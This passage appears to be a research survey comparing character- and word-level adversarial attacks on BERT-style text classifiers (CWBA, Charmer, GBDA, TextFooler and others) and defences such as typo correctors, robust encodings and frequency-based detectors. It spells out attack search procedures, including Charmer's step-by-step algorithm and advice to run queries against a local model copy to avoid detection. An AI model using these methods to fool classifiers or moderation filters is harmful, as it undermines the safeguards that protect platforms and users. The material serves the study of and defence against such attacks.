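BERTScore compares the altered text with the original. For each original token, it finds the most similar token in the altered text, using vectors that depend on the surrounding words. It then averages these similarities, giving rare words more weight. Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and chose λ_sim between 20 and 200.

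The table compares three ways to fill the gap in "in a … of optimism", using invented numbers. The correct label starts with a lead of 4 points, κ is 5 and λ_sim is 20. The calculation includes only how improbable the word itself is, although a real attack also counts its effect on the words that follow.

| Word | Margin loss | −log *p* | 20 × (1 − BERTScore) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
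| mood | 9 | 1.6 | 0 | 10.6 |
| moon | 0 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| spirit | 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

The attack would choose "moon" if it used only the margin loss. With all three terms, it chooses "spirit", which fools the classifier by a smaller margin but fits the sentence.

GBDA was still a strong attack with these terms, according to its own paper. The table shows the results on BERT.

| Collection | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sentence similarity |
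| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 |
| DBPedia articles | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |

Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 classifier with and without the fluency term, keeping other settings the same, to show what the term does. One of the original news items was about the European Commission's plan to approve talks on Turkey's accession to the EU. Without the fluency term, the attack changed "European Commission" to "Thecom Commission" and "accession talks" to "accessrage negotiations". With it, the Commission became the "eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona instead of Turkey.

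The similarity term was active in both versions, so BERTScore alone didn't prevent the gibberish. Adding the fluency term produced real words and mostly correct grammar, but the story still didn't make sense, since Barcelona is a city in a country that already belongs to the EU. In a second item, "personal computers" became "personal consumers", which is grammatical but wrong. The comparison covers only these two news items and gives no perplexity figures for the two versions, so it is hard to say how much the fluency term helps on average.

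### Why letters would gain less

A fluency term can only rank the candidates available. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and for almost any gap, several of them fit. An attack that can use the whole vocabulary could replace "mood" after "in a" with "spirit", "wave", "burst" or "moment". If it can change only one letter, it has 11 real words to choose from for "mood", none of which fits, and no real words for "economy".

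The fluency term might also fail to distinguish between misspellings. Suppose that every misspelling of "economy" splits into three pieces, each with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The three pieces then add about 21 to NLL whichever letter changes. Because this penalty is the same for every misspelling, it doesn't affect which one the attack chooses. It can only make the attack leave the word alone, if its weight is high enough.

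In practice the penalties would differ somewhat. Common typos appear in web text, so a language model trained on it should assign them a higher probability than "econ0my". A fluency term could therefore steer an attack towards mistakes that people really make. That might make the text less suspicious, though the word would still be misspelled.

GBDA replaces one token with one token, and Guo and colleagues say that their method doesn't easily extend to insertions and deletions. This is an obstacle for character swaps because changing a letter often changes the number of tokens in a word. CWBA avoids the problem by splitting the word in advance, but "economy" would rarely, if ever, appear as *econ*, *##o* and *##my* in a language model's training data. The model would probably assign a low probability to even the correctly spelled word in that form.

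An attack that tests finished texts, such as Charmer, could avoid this problem by adding each text's perplexity to its score, but it would still have too few suitable words to choose from.

Attacks that aim for fluent text tend to change larger units. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) argue in *R&R* that earlier attacks fall short on fluency and similarity because they choose each change for its power to mislead the classifier. Their attack rewrites parts of a sentence and scores the result on fluency, similarity and misclassification together, so it can keep a change that improves fluency but doesn't yet help fool the classifier. They report success rates 12.8% to 16.2% above the best earlier methods, so improving fluency doesn't have to lower the success rate when there are many ways to rewrite a sentence.

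Character attacks more often rely on fixed rules than on a language model. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) only allows changes inside a word: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a character from an adjacent key. The attack tries all of these edits until the label changes. If no single edit is enough, it keeps the most damaging one and tries a second. Other attacks also skip short words or forbid special characters. Under such rules, "mood" can still become "moid", which looks more like a typing error than "mooP" but fits the sentence no better.

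## Fluency and meaning compared with word-level attacks

Word-level attacks mostly avoid misspellings like "econ0my", but a reader can't correct a wrong word as easily as a typo. The 2022 paper on CWBA and the 2024 paper on Charmer each tested both kinds of attack on BERT classifiers, but they report very different figures for some of the same attacks.

### How word-level attacks choose their words

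TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack are black-box attacks from 2020. They estimate which positions in a text matter most to the classifier, collect candidate words for those positions, and keep the ones that damage its predictions most. They differ mainly in where the candidates come from.

TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. It compares words using vectors that don't change with context, so "stricken" has the same vector whether it describes a company or a widow. Guo and colleagues say that restricting replacements in this way tends to produce unnatural changes that don't fit the context. In a news item about a pension dispute, TextFooler turned "talks with stricken parent firm Federal Mogul" into "chatter with bereaved parenting corporations Canada Mogul". Most of the new words are related to the ones they replaced, but the phrase makes no sense.

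BAE and BERT-Attack find candidate replacements using BERT's ability to predict words from context, which fine-tuning for classification removes. BAE changed the film review "it's a charming and often affecting journey" to "it's a dark and often winding journey". The new sentence is fluent but no longer praises the film, because a word can fit the context without being a synonym of the word it replaces.

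BERT-Attack can also misspell words, even though it is a word-level attack. When BERT splits a word into pieces, BERT-Attack looks for candidates for each piece and then tries out combinations, which can produce strings that aren't words. In the examples that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print, "heralding" became "heraldof" and "inventive" became "inventexperienced".

TextGrad (2023) is a white-box attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as a variant of GBDA that is more efficient and designed for use in training. GBDA is a gradient-based word-level attack by Guo and colleagues.

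HotFlip's word-level version has much stricter rules than these attacks, which is why it succeeded on only 2% of film reviews (41 examples). Two of the five examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues print replace "good" with "terrific" and "nice" with "wonderful" in negative reviews. These are about as good as adversarial examples can be, because the wording becomes more positive and the classifier's error can't be blamed on the new word. They add that such examples are not abundant. TextFooler later succeeded against BERT on 95% of reviews from the same collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2 in its two-label form). Its looser rules probably explain a large part of the difference.

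### The same reviews under eight attacks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues print each attack's version of the first three correctly classified texts from each collection. The table shows two film reviews, the first positive and the second negative. The paper prints some unusual characters as Unicode numbers, but the table shows the characters themselves.

| Attack | Positive review | Negative review |
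| --- | --- | --- |
| None | it's a charming and often affecting journey | unflinchingly bleak and desperate |
| TextFooler (words) | it's a cutie and often afflicts journey | unflinchingly eerie and desperate |
| BAE (words) | it's a dark and often winding journey | unflinchingly happy and desperate |
| BERT-Attack (words) | it's a one and often another journey | unflinchingly dark and desperate |
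| TextGrad (words) | it's a dangerous and often affecting travelling | unflinchingly dark and desperate |
| GBDA (words) | it's a colourful and not affecting journey | unflinchingly picturesque and desperate |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | it's a Wcharming and otfen affceting journey | unflinchingly blak and despertae |
| CWBA (characters) | it's a charʀing a→d of wen affe郎ting joٹney | unfl的aringly byaak ayod deshilarate |
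| Charmer (characters) | it's a %harming and often affecting journey | unflinchingly ableak and desperate |

All of these changed the predicted label except BERT-Attack's version of the positive review.

Word-level attacks produce the best text in the table. "Unflinchingly dark and desperate" is fluent, means almost the same as the original, and shows no sign of alteration. None of the character attacks produces anything comparable. But three of the five word-level versions of the positive review are ungrammatical, and the other two lose much of the praise.

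CWBA's versions are the hardest to read. The attack altered five of the seven words in the positive review and all four in the negative one. Some of the new symbols are Chinese or Arabic characters, because CWBA can choose any entry in BERT's vocabulary, which includes them. When CWBA replaces a one-letter piece, its length term even favours these characters, since a single one has the right length. The visual term should count against them, but it has a much smaller weight.

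Charmer changed one character in each review. A reader can restore "charming" at once, but "%harming" doesn't look like an ordinary typing error.

Word-level attacks can damage meaning more than character swaps when the answer depends on a single word. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair is "The new rights are nice enough" and "Everyone really likes the newest benefits", for which the correct answer is "neither". TextFooler and BAE changed "everyone" to "nobody", while TextGrad and BERT-Attack changed "likes" to "hates". Most readers would now say that the second sentence contradicts the first, so a classifier that switches to "contradiction" is right.

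Character attacks can have this problem too. Charmer allows edits that produce real words, and it changed "likes" to "Yikes" in the same sentence. An older attack that also tries character edits one by one, from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, produced "Everyone really lies the newest benefits". In another sentence, Charmer turned "are not able to be searched" into "are Got able to be searched", which damages the negation. Readers can probably work out the intended words in all three from the grammar, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

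### CWBA's own comparison

Liu and colleagues compared CWBA with five other attacks on 1,000 texts from AG News. BERT's accuracy was 95.1% before the attacks. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Attack | Accuracy after | Success rate | Queries | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWBA (characters) | 3.2% | 97% | 6.1 | 17.3 |
| GBDA (words) | 3.5% | 96% | 5.8 | 76.3 |
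| BERT-Attack (words) | 10.6% | 89% | 213 | 83.4 |
| TextFooler (words) | 12.6% | 87% | 357 | 97.5 |
| BAE (words) | 13.0% | 86% | 419 | 65.2 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 23.7% | 75% | 319 | 23.4 |

CWBA has the highest success rate and the smallest edit distance, although its lead over GBDA in accuracy is only 0.3 points. Edit distance also inherently favours character attacks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing a word takes about as many edits as the word has letters, however well the new word fits.

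In the 25-word news item about the pension dispute, CWBA altered 11 words, TextFooler altered 10, and Charmer altered two.

The CWBA paper's accuracies and query counts for BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler on AG News, Yelp and IMDB may not be new measurements. All nine pairs of figures are identical to those Guo and colleagues had already published. Both groups say they drew 1,000 test texts at random, so a new run would be very unlikely to match all nine pairs. Liu and colleagues probably copied the figures, in which case the edit distances must come from a separate run, since Guo and colleagues don't report any.

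### The 2024 re-test

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran all of these attacks on publicly available BERT classifiers, using default settings for every attack except their own. They measured sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Attack | AG News: success | Edits | Similarity | SST-2: success | Edits | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE (words) | 17.1% | 15.1 | 0.97 | 66.4% | 10.1 | 0.83 |
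| BERT-Attack (words) | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 | 69.6% | 12.2 | 0.87 |
| GBDA (words) | 42.1% | 17.8 | 0.93 | 83.4% | 12.2 | 0.85 |
| TextFooler (words) | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 |
| TextGrad (words) | 85.9% | 55.4 | 0.77 | 94.0% | 21.6 | 0.75 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| CWBA (characters) | 86.7% | 15.7 | 0.65 | 72.9% | 8.6 | 0.53 |
| Charmer (characters) | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.90 |

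CWBA has the lowest similarity in both collections, well below TextFooler's, even though it makes far fewer edits. Charmer, which also edits characters, makes the fewest edits and has nearly the highest similarity, so character edits don't have to reduce similarity as much as CWBA's do.

CWBA's similarity also depends on the target model. On AG News, it was 0.64 for ALBERT, close to the result for BERT, but 0.86 for RoBERTa. The attack needed about 14 edits on RoBERTa, slightly fewer than on BERT. The paper doesn't explain why the similarity was so much higher for RoBERTa.

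The re-test also included Llama 2-Chat 7B, a text-generating model from 2023, which classified reviews by completing a prompt. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 reviews with 2.6 edits and a similarity of 0.83. TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% with 20.9 edits and a similarity of 0.79. Character edits thus remained effective on a much larger, though now old, model.

### Why the two papers disagree about GBDA

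GBDA made 76.3 edits per text in the CWBA paper and 17.8 in the re-test. Neither paper explains the gap. Liu and colleagues count edits by adding up the edit distances of the altered words, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare the complete texts. These methods should give similar results when an attack replaces words one for one, so the difference in counting is unlikely to explain the fourfold gap.

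A more likely explanation is that GBDA ran with different settings in the re-test. Guo and colleagues chose weights between 20 and 200 for its similarity term, and show that a higher weight makes the changes less aggressive but the altered texts less likely to fool other classifiers. A high weight would explain both the smaller number of edits in the re-test and the drop in success from about 96% to 42%. It would also fit the rise in similarity scores from 0.82 in GBDA's own paper to 0.93 in the re-test.

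BERT-Attack and BAE changed in the same way. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 89% to 30%, and its edits fell from 83.4 to 20.7. BAE's success rate fell from 86% to 17%, and its edits fell from 65.2 to 15.1. All three attacks made about a quarter as many edits and succeeded far less often, as expected from more cautious settings. TextFooler fits this pattern less well, because its edits fell by nearly half but its success rate fell only eight percentage points.

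Differences in which texts are averaged may add to the effect. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute one unusually low edit count to the attack's failures on hard examples, which suggests that their averages include only successful attacks. If so, GBDA's average of 17.8 edits covers only the 42% of articles that were easiest to attack. An attack that also succeeds on harder articles needs more edits for them, which raises its average.

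A single row of the table therefore can't show which attack produces better text. BAE has a high similarity of 0.97 on AG News, but it failed on five out of six articles. It would be fairer to compare the attacks at the same success rate, or on the texts where all of them succeed.

### How Charmer finds its edits

Charmer works with finished texts, so it needs neither gradients nor word pieces. It treats insertions, deletions and replacements as one operation by imagining an empty slot before, between and after the characters. "Hello" has five letters and six slots, which makes 11 positions. Filling a slot inserts a character, emptying a letter's position deletes it, and putting another character there replaces it. The attack then repeats four steps:

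1. Put a space at each position in turn, or remove the space if there already is one, and run the classifier on the result.
2. Keep the 20 positions where this raises the loss most.
3. At each of these positions, try a deletion and every character in the alphabet, running the classifier on every version.
4. Keep the version with the highest loss. Stop if the label is now wrong, and otherwise start again from this version.

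The limit is 10 edits, or 20 for the longer texts of AG News. Charmer's alphabet contains only characters that occur in the collection, 82 for AG News. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose this rule to keep out unfamiliar characters, such as a Chinese character in an English news story.

A 200-character text has 401 positions. Testing every possible edit would take 401 × 83, or about 33,000 runs of the classifier. For each edit it makes, Charmer uses 401 runs to choose the positions and 20 × 83 to test changes there, about 2,060 in total. At an average of 3.7 edits, that makes roughly 7,600 runs per text. This took about 9 seconds on a data-centre GPU, because the classifier can process many versions at once. A real service would probably notice so many queries from one user, so an attacker would be better off running Charmer on a local copy of the model.

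Keeping only one position in the second step reduces the time on AG News to 3.1 seconds. The success rate falls to 95.9% and the number of edits rises to 4.9.

Charmer's most common edits put punctuation marks and special characters into words, as in "for$ce" for "force" and "no$an" for "nolan", which people rarely type by accident. The text stays readable because Charmer makes few edits, since it checks the real effect of each one and stops at the first wrong label. CWBA, by contrast, starts with at least two words and aims for a wrong label that leads by 7 points, which is more than it needs to change the prediction.

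### Is the damage due to characters or to gradients?

CWBA differs from Charmer in too many ways to show whether its gradient search is the cause. Abad Rocamora and colleagues make a closer comparison in an appendix by testing PGA-Charmer, a version of Charmer that uses projected gradient ascent.

This version chooses positions in the same way, but it doesn't run the classifier on every candidate text. It pads the candidates' embeddings to the same length and blends them into one input:

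input = Σ *u*(*i*) *E*(*i*)

Here *E*(*i*) contains the embeddings of candidate text *i*, and the weights *u*(*i*) are non-negative and add up to 1. As with CWBA's mixtures of word pieces, the loss then has a gradient for each weight. The attack repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then corrects them so they add up to 1 again. If a step changes three candidates' weights to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2, the correction subtracts about 0.067 from each, leaving about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03. At the end, the attack uses the candidate with the largest weight.

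The gradient version did worse than the original. On AG News, it had a success rate of 86.9% with 7.3 edits, compared with 98.5% and 3.7 edits for the original. On SST-2, it succeeded on 97.5% of reviews with 2.7 edits, compared with 100% and 1.5 edits for the original. Both versions edit characters, so the difference must come from the search. A likely reason is that the candidate with the most weight in a blend isn't always the one that does the most damage on its own.

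Together with two of the word-level attacks, this allows a rough comparison of character-level with word-level attacks, and of query-based with gradient-based ones. The table gives the similarity on AG News first, then on SST-2.

| | Queries only | Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | Charmer: 0.95, 0.90 | PGA-Charmer: 0.87, 0.84 |
| Words | TextFooler: 0.84, 0.82 | TextGrad: 0.77, 0.75 |

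Attacks that use gradients score 0.06 to 0.08 lower than those that don't, and word-level attacks score 0.08 to 0.11 lower than character-level ones. This suggests that using gradient search and replacing whole words both make the text less similar to the original, while character edits alone do relatively little harm.

But the pattern depends on which attacks the table includes. Replacing TextGrad with GBDA would make gradients appear to raise the similarity of word-level attacks, though at a much lower success rate on AG News, while replacing PGA-Charmer with CWBA would make them appear disastrous for character attacks. TextFooler and TextGrad also differ in how they find candidates and when they stop. Only the comparison between the two versions of Charmer comes close to changing one thing at a time.

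That comparison doesn't test HotFlip's way of using gradients either, because HotFlip scores each swap from the slope at the original text, whereas PGA-Charmer optimises a blend of complete texts. The result does suggest that gradient-based attacks don't have to reduce similarity as much as CWBA does. PGA-Charmer also uses gradients and has about the same success rate on AG News, but it makes fewer than half as many edits and reaches a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for CWBA.

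To separate the two causes properly, researchers would need to run four versions of one program, changing either characters or words and choosing the changes with either gradients or queries. Each version would need the same texts, the same stopping rule and comparable limits on the candidates. The researchers would also need to measure fluency separately, because the similarity scores don't measure it.

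### Similarity scores don't measure fluency

Sentence similarity measures how close the altered text is to the original, not how well it is written. Charmer scores 0.95 on AG News, although its altered news items include "SeZond Private Team" and "YuQan SpaceFlight". A skilful paraphrase could be more fluent than the original and still get a lower score.

Text length also affects similarity. One broken word in a 40-word news item leaves most of the sentence vector's input unchanged, but in a four-word review it is a quarter of the words. This may be why BAE's similarity falls from 0.97 on AG News to 0.83 on SST-2, even though it makes fewer edits there.

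Neither comparison reports perplexity or counts grammatical errors, so their only evidence on fluency is the printed examples. In these, word-level attacks produce both the most natural sentences and some of the worst grammar. The perplexity figures for *SemAttack* and HotFlip on Chinese titles can't be used to compare word-level with character-level attacks, since both attacks replaced characters.

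Either kind of attack could do better on perplexity, depending on the edits. As an invented example, suppose a review has 10 tokens with an average −log *p* of 4, which gives a perplexity of 55. If one misspelling replaces a token with three fragments at 7 each, the total is 57 over 12 tokens, for a perplexity of about 116. If a word-level attack instead replaces two words with unsuitable ones at 10 each, the total is 52 over 10 tokens, for a perplexity of 181. The typo does better here, but a word-level attack that made a single replacement like "dark" for "bleak" would easily have a lower perplexity than the typo.

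Perplexity would also understate the damage from some misspellings. When a tokenizer splits a misspelled word into fragments, the later fragments may be fairly easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers the average for the text. A count of misspelled words and grammatical errors would complement perplexity because it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

### Whether people still choose the original label

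Several researchers have tested whether character attacks preserve meaning by asking people to label the original and altered texts. The table shows their results. For toxic comments, the figures are the share of comments that annotators judged toxic.

| Attack | Texts | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | AG News | 87.5% | 85.7% | 1.8 |
| Gil and colleagues' attack | Toxic comments | 89.8% | 87.6% | 2.2 |
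| AdvChar | WeChat descriptions | – | – | About 4 |
| CWBA | ATIS (air travel questions) | 97.2% | 94.5% | 2.7 |
| CWBA | SNIPS (a similar labelling task) | 96.3% | 92.1% | 4.2 |
| CWBA | Yelp reviews | 91.2% | 82.2% | 9.0 |
| CWBA | AG News | 90.3% | 80.8% | 9.5 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three crowd workers label each of 600 news items, half of them altered. The figures are medians across participants. The test used the character-level classifier, so the result doesn't describe an attack on BERT.

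Liu and colleagues used 100 sentences from each of four collections, with three judges for each, and conclude that CWBA preserves the labels. That is fair for ATIS and SNIPS, where the attack makes about two edits per labelled item, but generous for Yelp and AG News, where it averages 17 to 19 edits per text and the judges' error rate roughly doubled. On AG News, the error rate rose from 9.7% to 19.2%. If the additional errors come from texts whose topic is no longer clear, about one in ten of the altered AG News texts is not a proper adversarial example.

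The drops are uncertain because each collection had only 100 sentences. The difference between 2.7 and 4.2 points could easily be chance, though the larger drops on Yelp and AG News are less likely to be. It is also unclear whether the same judges saw both versions of a text. If they did, remembering the original would have helped them label the altered one, and the true drop would be larger.

HotFlip and CWBA both altered AG News items, but their results aren't directly comparable because different people did the labelling, and HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters while CWBA could change up to 15 words. Still, the amount of damage to the text could plausibly explain the difference in results. If so, Charmer's 3.7 edits should preserve labels better than CWBA's 17, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues support this with similarity scores and edit distances, not human judgments.

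The available figures for word-level attacks concern meaning more than labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the TextGrad paper, which reports that 56.5% of its attacks change the meaning of the sentence. They also cite Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023), who concluded that the leading word-level attacks aren't imperceptible in practice. Guo and colleagues, citing Morris and colleagues (2020), say that word replacement often introduces errors of grammar or meaning.

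The 56.5% figure isn't directly comparable with CWBA's 9.5 points, because a sentence's meaning can change while its label stays the same. When GBDA moved Turkey's accession talks to Barcelona, it made the story false, but a reader would still label it world news. A change of meaning is much more likely to change the correct label in sentiment analysis, and even more so in tasks like MNLI.

TextGrad misled BERT on 85.9% of AG News items in the re-test, but if 56.5% of those successes were invalid, the rate would fall to about 37%. That estimate is pessimistic because AG News is labelled by topic, and many of the changed sentences would keep their label. Charmer's 98.5% may also need correcting, though probably by much less.

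## How easily people and programs detect and repair the swaps

Noticing that a text has been altered, finding the changed word, and restoring the original are tasks of different difficulty. A moderator who blocks suspicious messages only has to notice the edit, but a developer who wants the classifier to give the right label has to restore the word or at least keep the edit from affecting the result.

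"mooP" is easy to detect and repair, because a reader sees the typo at once and can guess "mood". When a word-level attack changes "bleak" to "dark" in a film review, a reader has no reason to suspect anything. "Culkin infuses none of the charm" falls in between, because a reader may find "infuses" odd but would have to guess whether the reviewer wrote "exudes", "shows" or "has".

### What readers notice

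The judges who labelled CWBA's altered texts for Liu and colleagues also had to identify and correct the changed words.

| Collection | Altered words identified | Altered words corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATIS (air travel questions) | 99.1% | 93.3% |
| SNIPS (a similar labelling task) | 97.8% | 90.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 92.4% | 83.1% |
| AG News | 93.4% | 82.4% |

The paper's description of the test lists DBPedia, but its table lists Yelp, so one of the two is wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figures for Yelp and AG News to the larger number of edits, which would make the original words harder to recognise. They don't say whether the correction rate covers all altered words or only those the judges had identified. If it covers only the identified words, the judges restored only about 77% of all altered words on AG News.

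The identification rates probably overstate how often an ordinary reader would spot the edits, because the judges knew the texts contained edits and were looking for them. The paper also doesn't report how often judges marked unaltered words, and a judge who marked every word would score 100%.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger test on word-level attacks. They asked 378 adults about film and service reviews altered by nine attacks, including TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack. They left out character-level attacks, reasoning that people detect them easily and that spelling and grammar checkers can reverse them.

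Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and said whether a person had written the review or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Without knowing how many words had changed, they located 45.3% of the altered words. In a second part, participants were told the exact number of altered words and asked to pick that many, and they found 52.4% of them.

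The second part is closer to the CWBA test because participants in both knew that the text contained changes. In these tests, people found about half of the words that word-level attacks had replaced and more than nine in ten of the words that CWBA had misspelled. The tests also differed in that Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants couldn't improve their score by marking extra words, and 59 of the 378 had only limited working proficiency in English. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

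CWBA makes about four times as many edits as Charmer on AG News, so readers may find Charmer's edits harder to spot. A reader would see "%harming" immediately in a seven-word review but might miss one changed letter in a long article.

Readers can't undo a word replacement they can't locate, which matters when the new word changes the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants chose the correct sentiment for 88.8% of unaltered reviews but 71.9% of altered ones. The figure was 55.4%, close to guessing, for reviews altered by BAE and 85.9% for those altered by TextFooler, so the problem varies a lot between word-level attacks.

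### Dictionary lookup and typo correction

The simplest automatic check looks up every word in a dictionary. It works particularly well against HotFlip, which only accepts new strings that are not in its vocabulary, so a check with the same vocabulary would flag every word the attack changes. In CWBA's version of the Steelers review, a dictionary would catch "robk", "riigs" and "bacy" but miss "staging". Against word-level attacks, it would catch only an occasional invented word, such as BERT-Attack's "heraldof".

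Checking words against a vocabulary also raises false alarms on names, slang and rare words. In the film reviews that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton used for *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, 5.25% of the test words didn't appear in the training reviews. If such words occurred at random, a check against the training vocabulary would flag about two-thirds of unaltered 20-word reviews. A larger dictionary would flag fewer, but it would also miss more typos that happen to form rare words.

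Pruthi and colleagues instead tried to restore the words by placing a typo corrector in front of the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore get the same representation, while "dwnbeat" differs from "downbeat" only by a missing *o*. A small recurrent network processes these representations for the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The researchers trained it to recover the original words from film reviews to which they had added typing errors.

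The corrector has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs an unknown-word symbol when none of them seems to fit. In those cases, the researchers tried keeping the word as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or passing it to a second corrector with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. They also tested After the Deadline, an open-source spell-checker that uses context. The table shows how often each corrector got a word wrong and how accurately BERT then classified the reviews. The attacker tried every allowed edit until the label changed.

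| In front of BERT | Words wrong | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words kept | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector, second corrector for unknown words | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector, "a" for unknown words | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

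The corrector that makes the fewest mistakes doesn't protect BERT best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = number of different inputs the classifier receives / number of misspellings tried

A corrector's sensitivity is the number of different outputs it produces divided by the number of misspellings tried, averaged over many sentences. If an attacker tries 100 misspellings of "charming" and the corrector turns them into 30 different outputs, the sensitivity is 30%, and the attacker can choose the most damaging of the 30. If the corrector turned every misspelling it couldn't resolve into "a", the classifier would lose the word, but the attacker would have far fewer versions to choose from. For BERT, the measured sensitivity was 30.3% when the corrector kept unknown words, 14.7% with the second corrector, and 11.3% when unknown words became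 "a".

The same reasoning explains why one edit hurt BERT more than a small word-reading model, a result that surprised the researchers. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word-reading model's from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-reading model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word. BERT can use the fragments of a misspelled word, but different misspellings split into different pieces, which gives the attacker more options. A model that read single letters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%, so reading letters or bytes instead of word pieces is not a defence by itself. However, the letter-reading model was a small recurrent network from 2019, and current byte-level models may do better.

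Replacing unknown words with "a" can lower accuracy when names matter. In a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89.0% to 84.0% with this method, partly because the corrector changed correctly spelled names. After two edits, however, accuracy was 82.5% with the corrector and 31.0% without it.

### Giving similar words the same code

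A corrector can still pick the wrong word, and checking all possible typos to find its worst mistake takes too long. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) avoid this by replacing words with shared codes instead of trying to recover the exact word. They sort the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and use each cluster's most frequent word as its code. They encode both BERT's training data and the texts it later classifies, so BERT receives only the codes.

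The defence assumes that an attacker may make one edit in every word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by exchanging two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters of each word must stay the same, and any new letter must be lowercase.

A typo such as "aet" could come from "at" or from "abet". The encoder assigns it to the more frequent word, "at". To choose the clusters, the method balances two quantities:

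stability = −Σ ρ(*w*) *n*(*w*)

fidelity = −Σ ρ(*w*) ‖*v*(*w*) − μ(*w*)‖²

score = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

Here ρ(*w*) is the word's share of all occurrences, *n*(*w*) is the number of different codes its typos can receive, and *v*(*w*) is its one-hot vector. μ(*w*) is the frequency-weighted average of the one-hot vectors in the word's cluster. Stability is best when all typos of a word get the same code, and fidelity is best when every word has its own code.

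Suppose "at" and "abet" were the only words, with shares of 90% and 10%. With separate codes, the typos of "at" always get one code, but those of "abet" can get two. Stability is then −(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −1.1, and fidelity is 0. With a shared code, stability improves to −1, while fidelity falls to −0.18. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3, which gives scores of −0.77 for separate codes and −0.754 for a shared one, so the two words go into the same cluster. BERT would then receive "at" wherever a text contained "abet", which seldom matters because "abet" is rare.

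Clustering also makes it possible to check every typo in the family. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 allowed misspellings, but most of them turn into the same few sequences of codes. In SST-2, 66% of the reviews have only one possible sequence, so no typo in the family can affect the prediction. For the other reviews, the researchers ran the classifier on each possible sequence. The table gives averages over six classification tasks.

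| System | No typos | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first three systems were tested with only a limited search over typos, so their worst-case accuracy is probably even lower. The figure for robust encodings covers every typo in the family. Robust encodings reduce accuracy on ordinary text by about 10 percentage points, and by 15.5 points on MNLI, where a single word can decide the answer.

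### Perplexity and word frequency

Spelling checks can't catch "dark" in place of "bleak", so defenders need other signals for word-level attacks. A perplexity filter flags a text when a language model finds it more improbable than a set limit, which might be chosen so that only 5% of ordinary texts exceed it. In principle the filter works against both character-level and word-level attacks, because misspellings and unsuitable words are both improbable. It would probably flag TextFooler's "chatter with bereaved parenting corporations" but pass "unflinchingly dark and desperate".

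Perplexity is an average, so a single edit is harder to detect in a longer text. In the invented 10-token review from the comparison with word-level attacks, one misspelling raised the perplexity from 55 to 116. In a 100-token text that also starts at 55, the same misspelling raises it only to 60, well within the normal variation between texts. A filter would therefore have a better chance against CWBA, which makes many edits, than against Charmer. An operator could also score short stretches of text separately, but names and slang would then cause more false alarms.

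Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, use word frequency instead. They noticed that attacks that replace words with synonyms tend to pick rarer words. In one such attack on IMDB film reviews, PWWS, the replaced words typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data and their replacements about 80 times. Their detector, FGWS, works in four steps:

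1. Find the words in the text that are rarer than a set limit.
2. For each one, collect WordNet synonyms and words with similar vectors.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent candidate, if that candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Run the classifier on both versions. Flag the text if confidence in the original prediction falls by more than a set amount.

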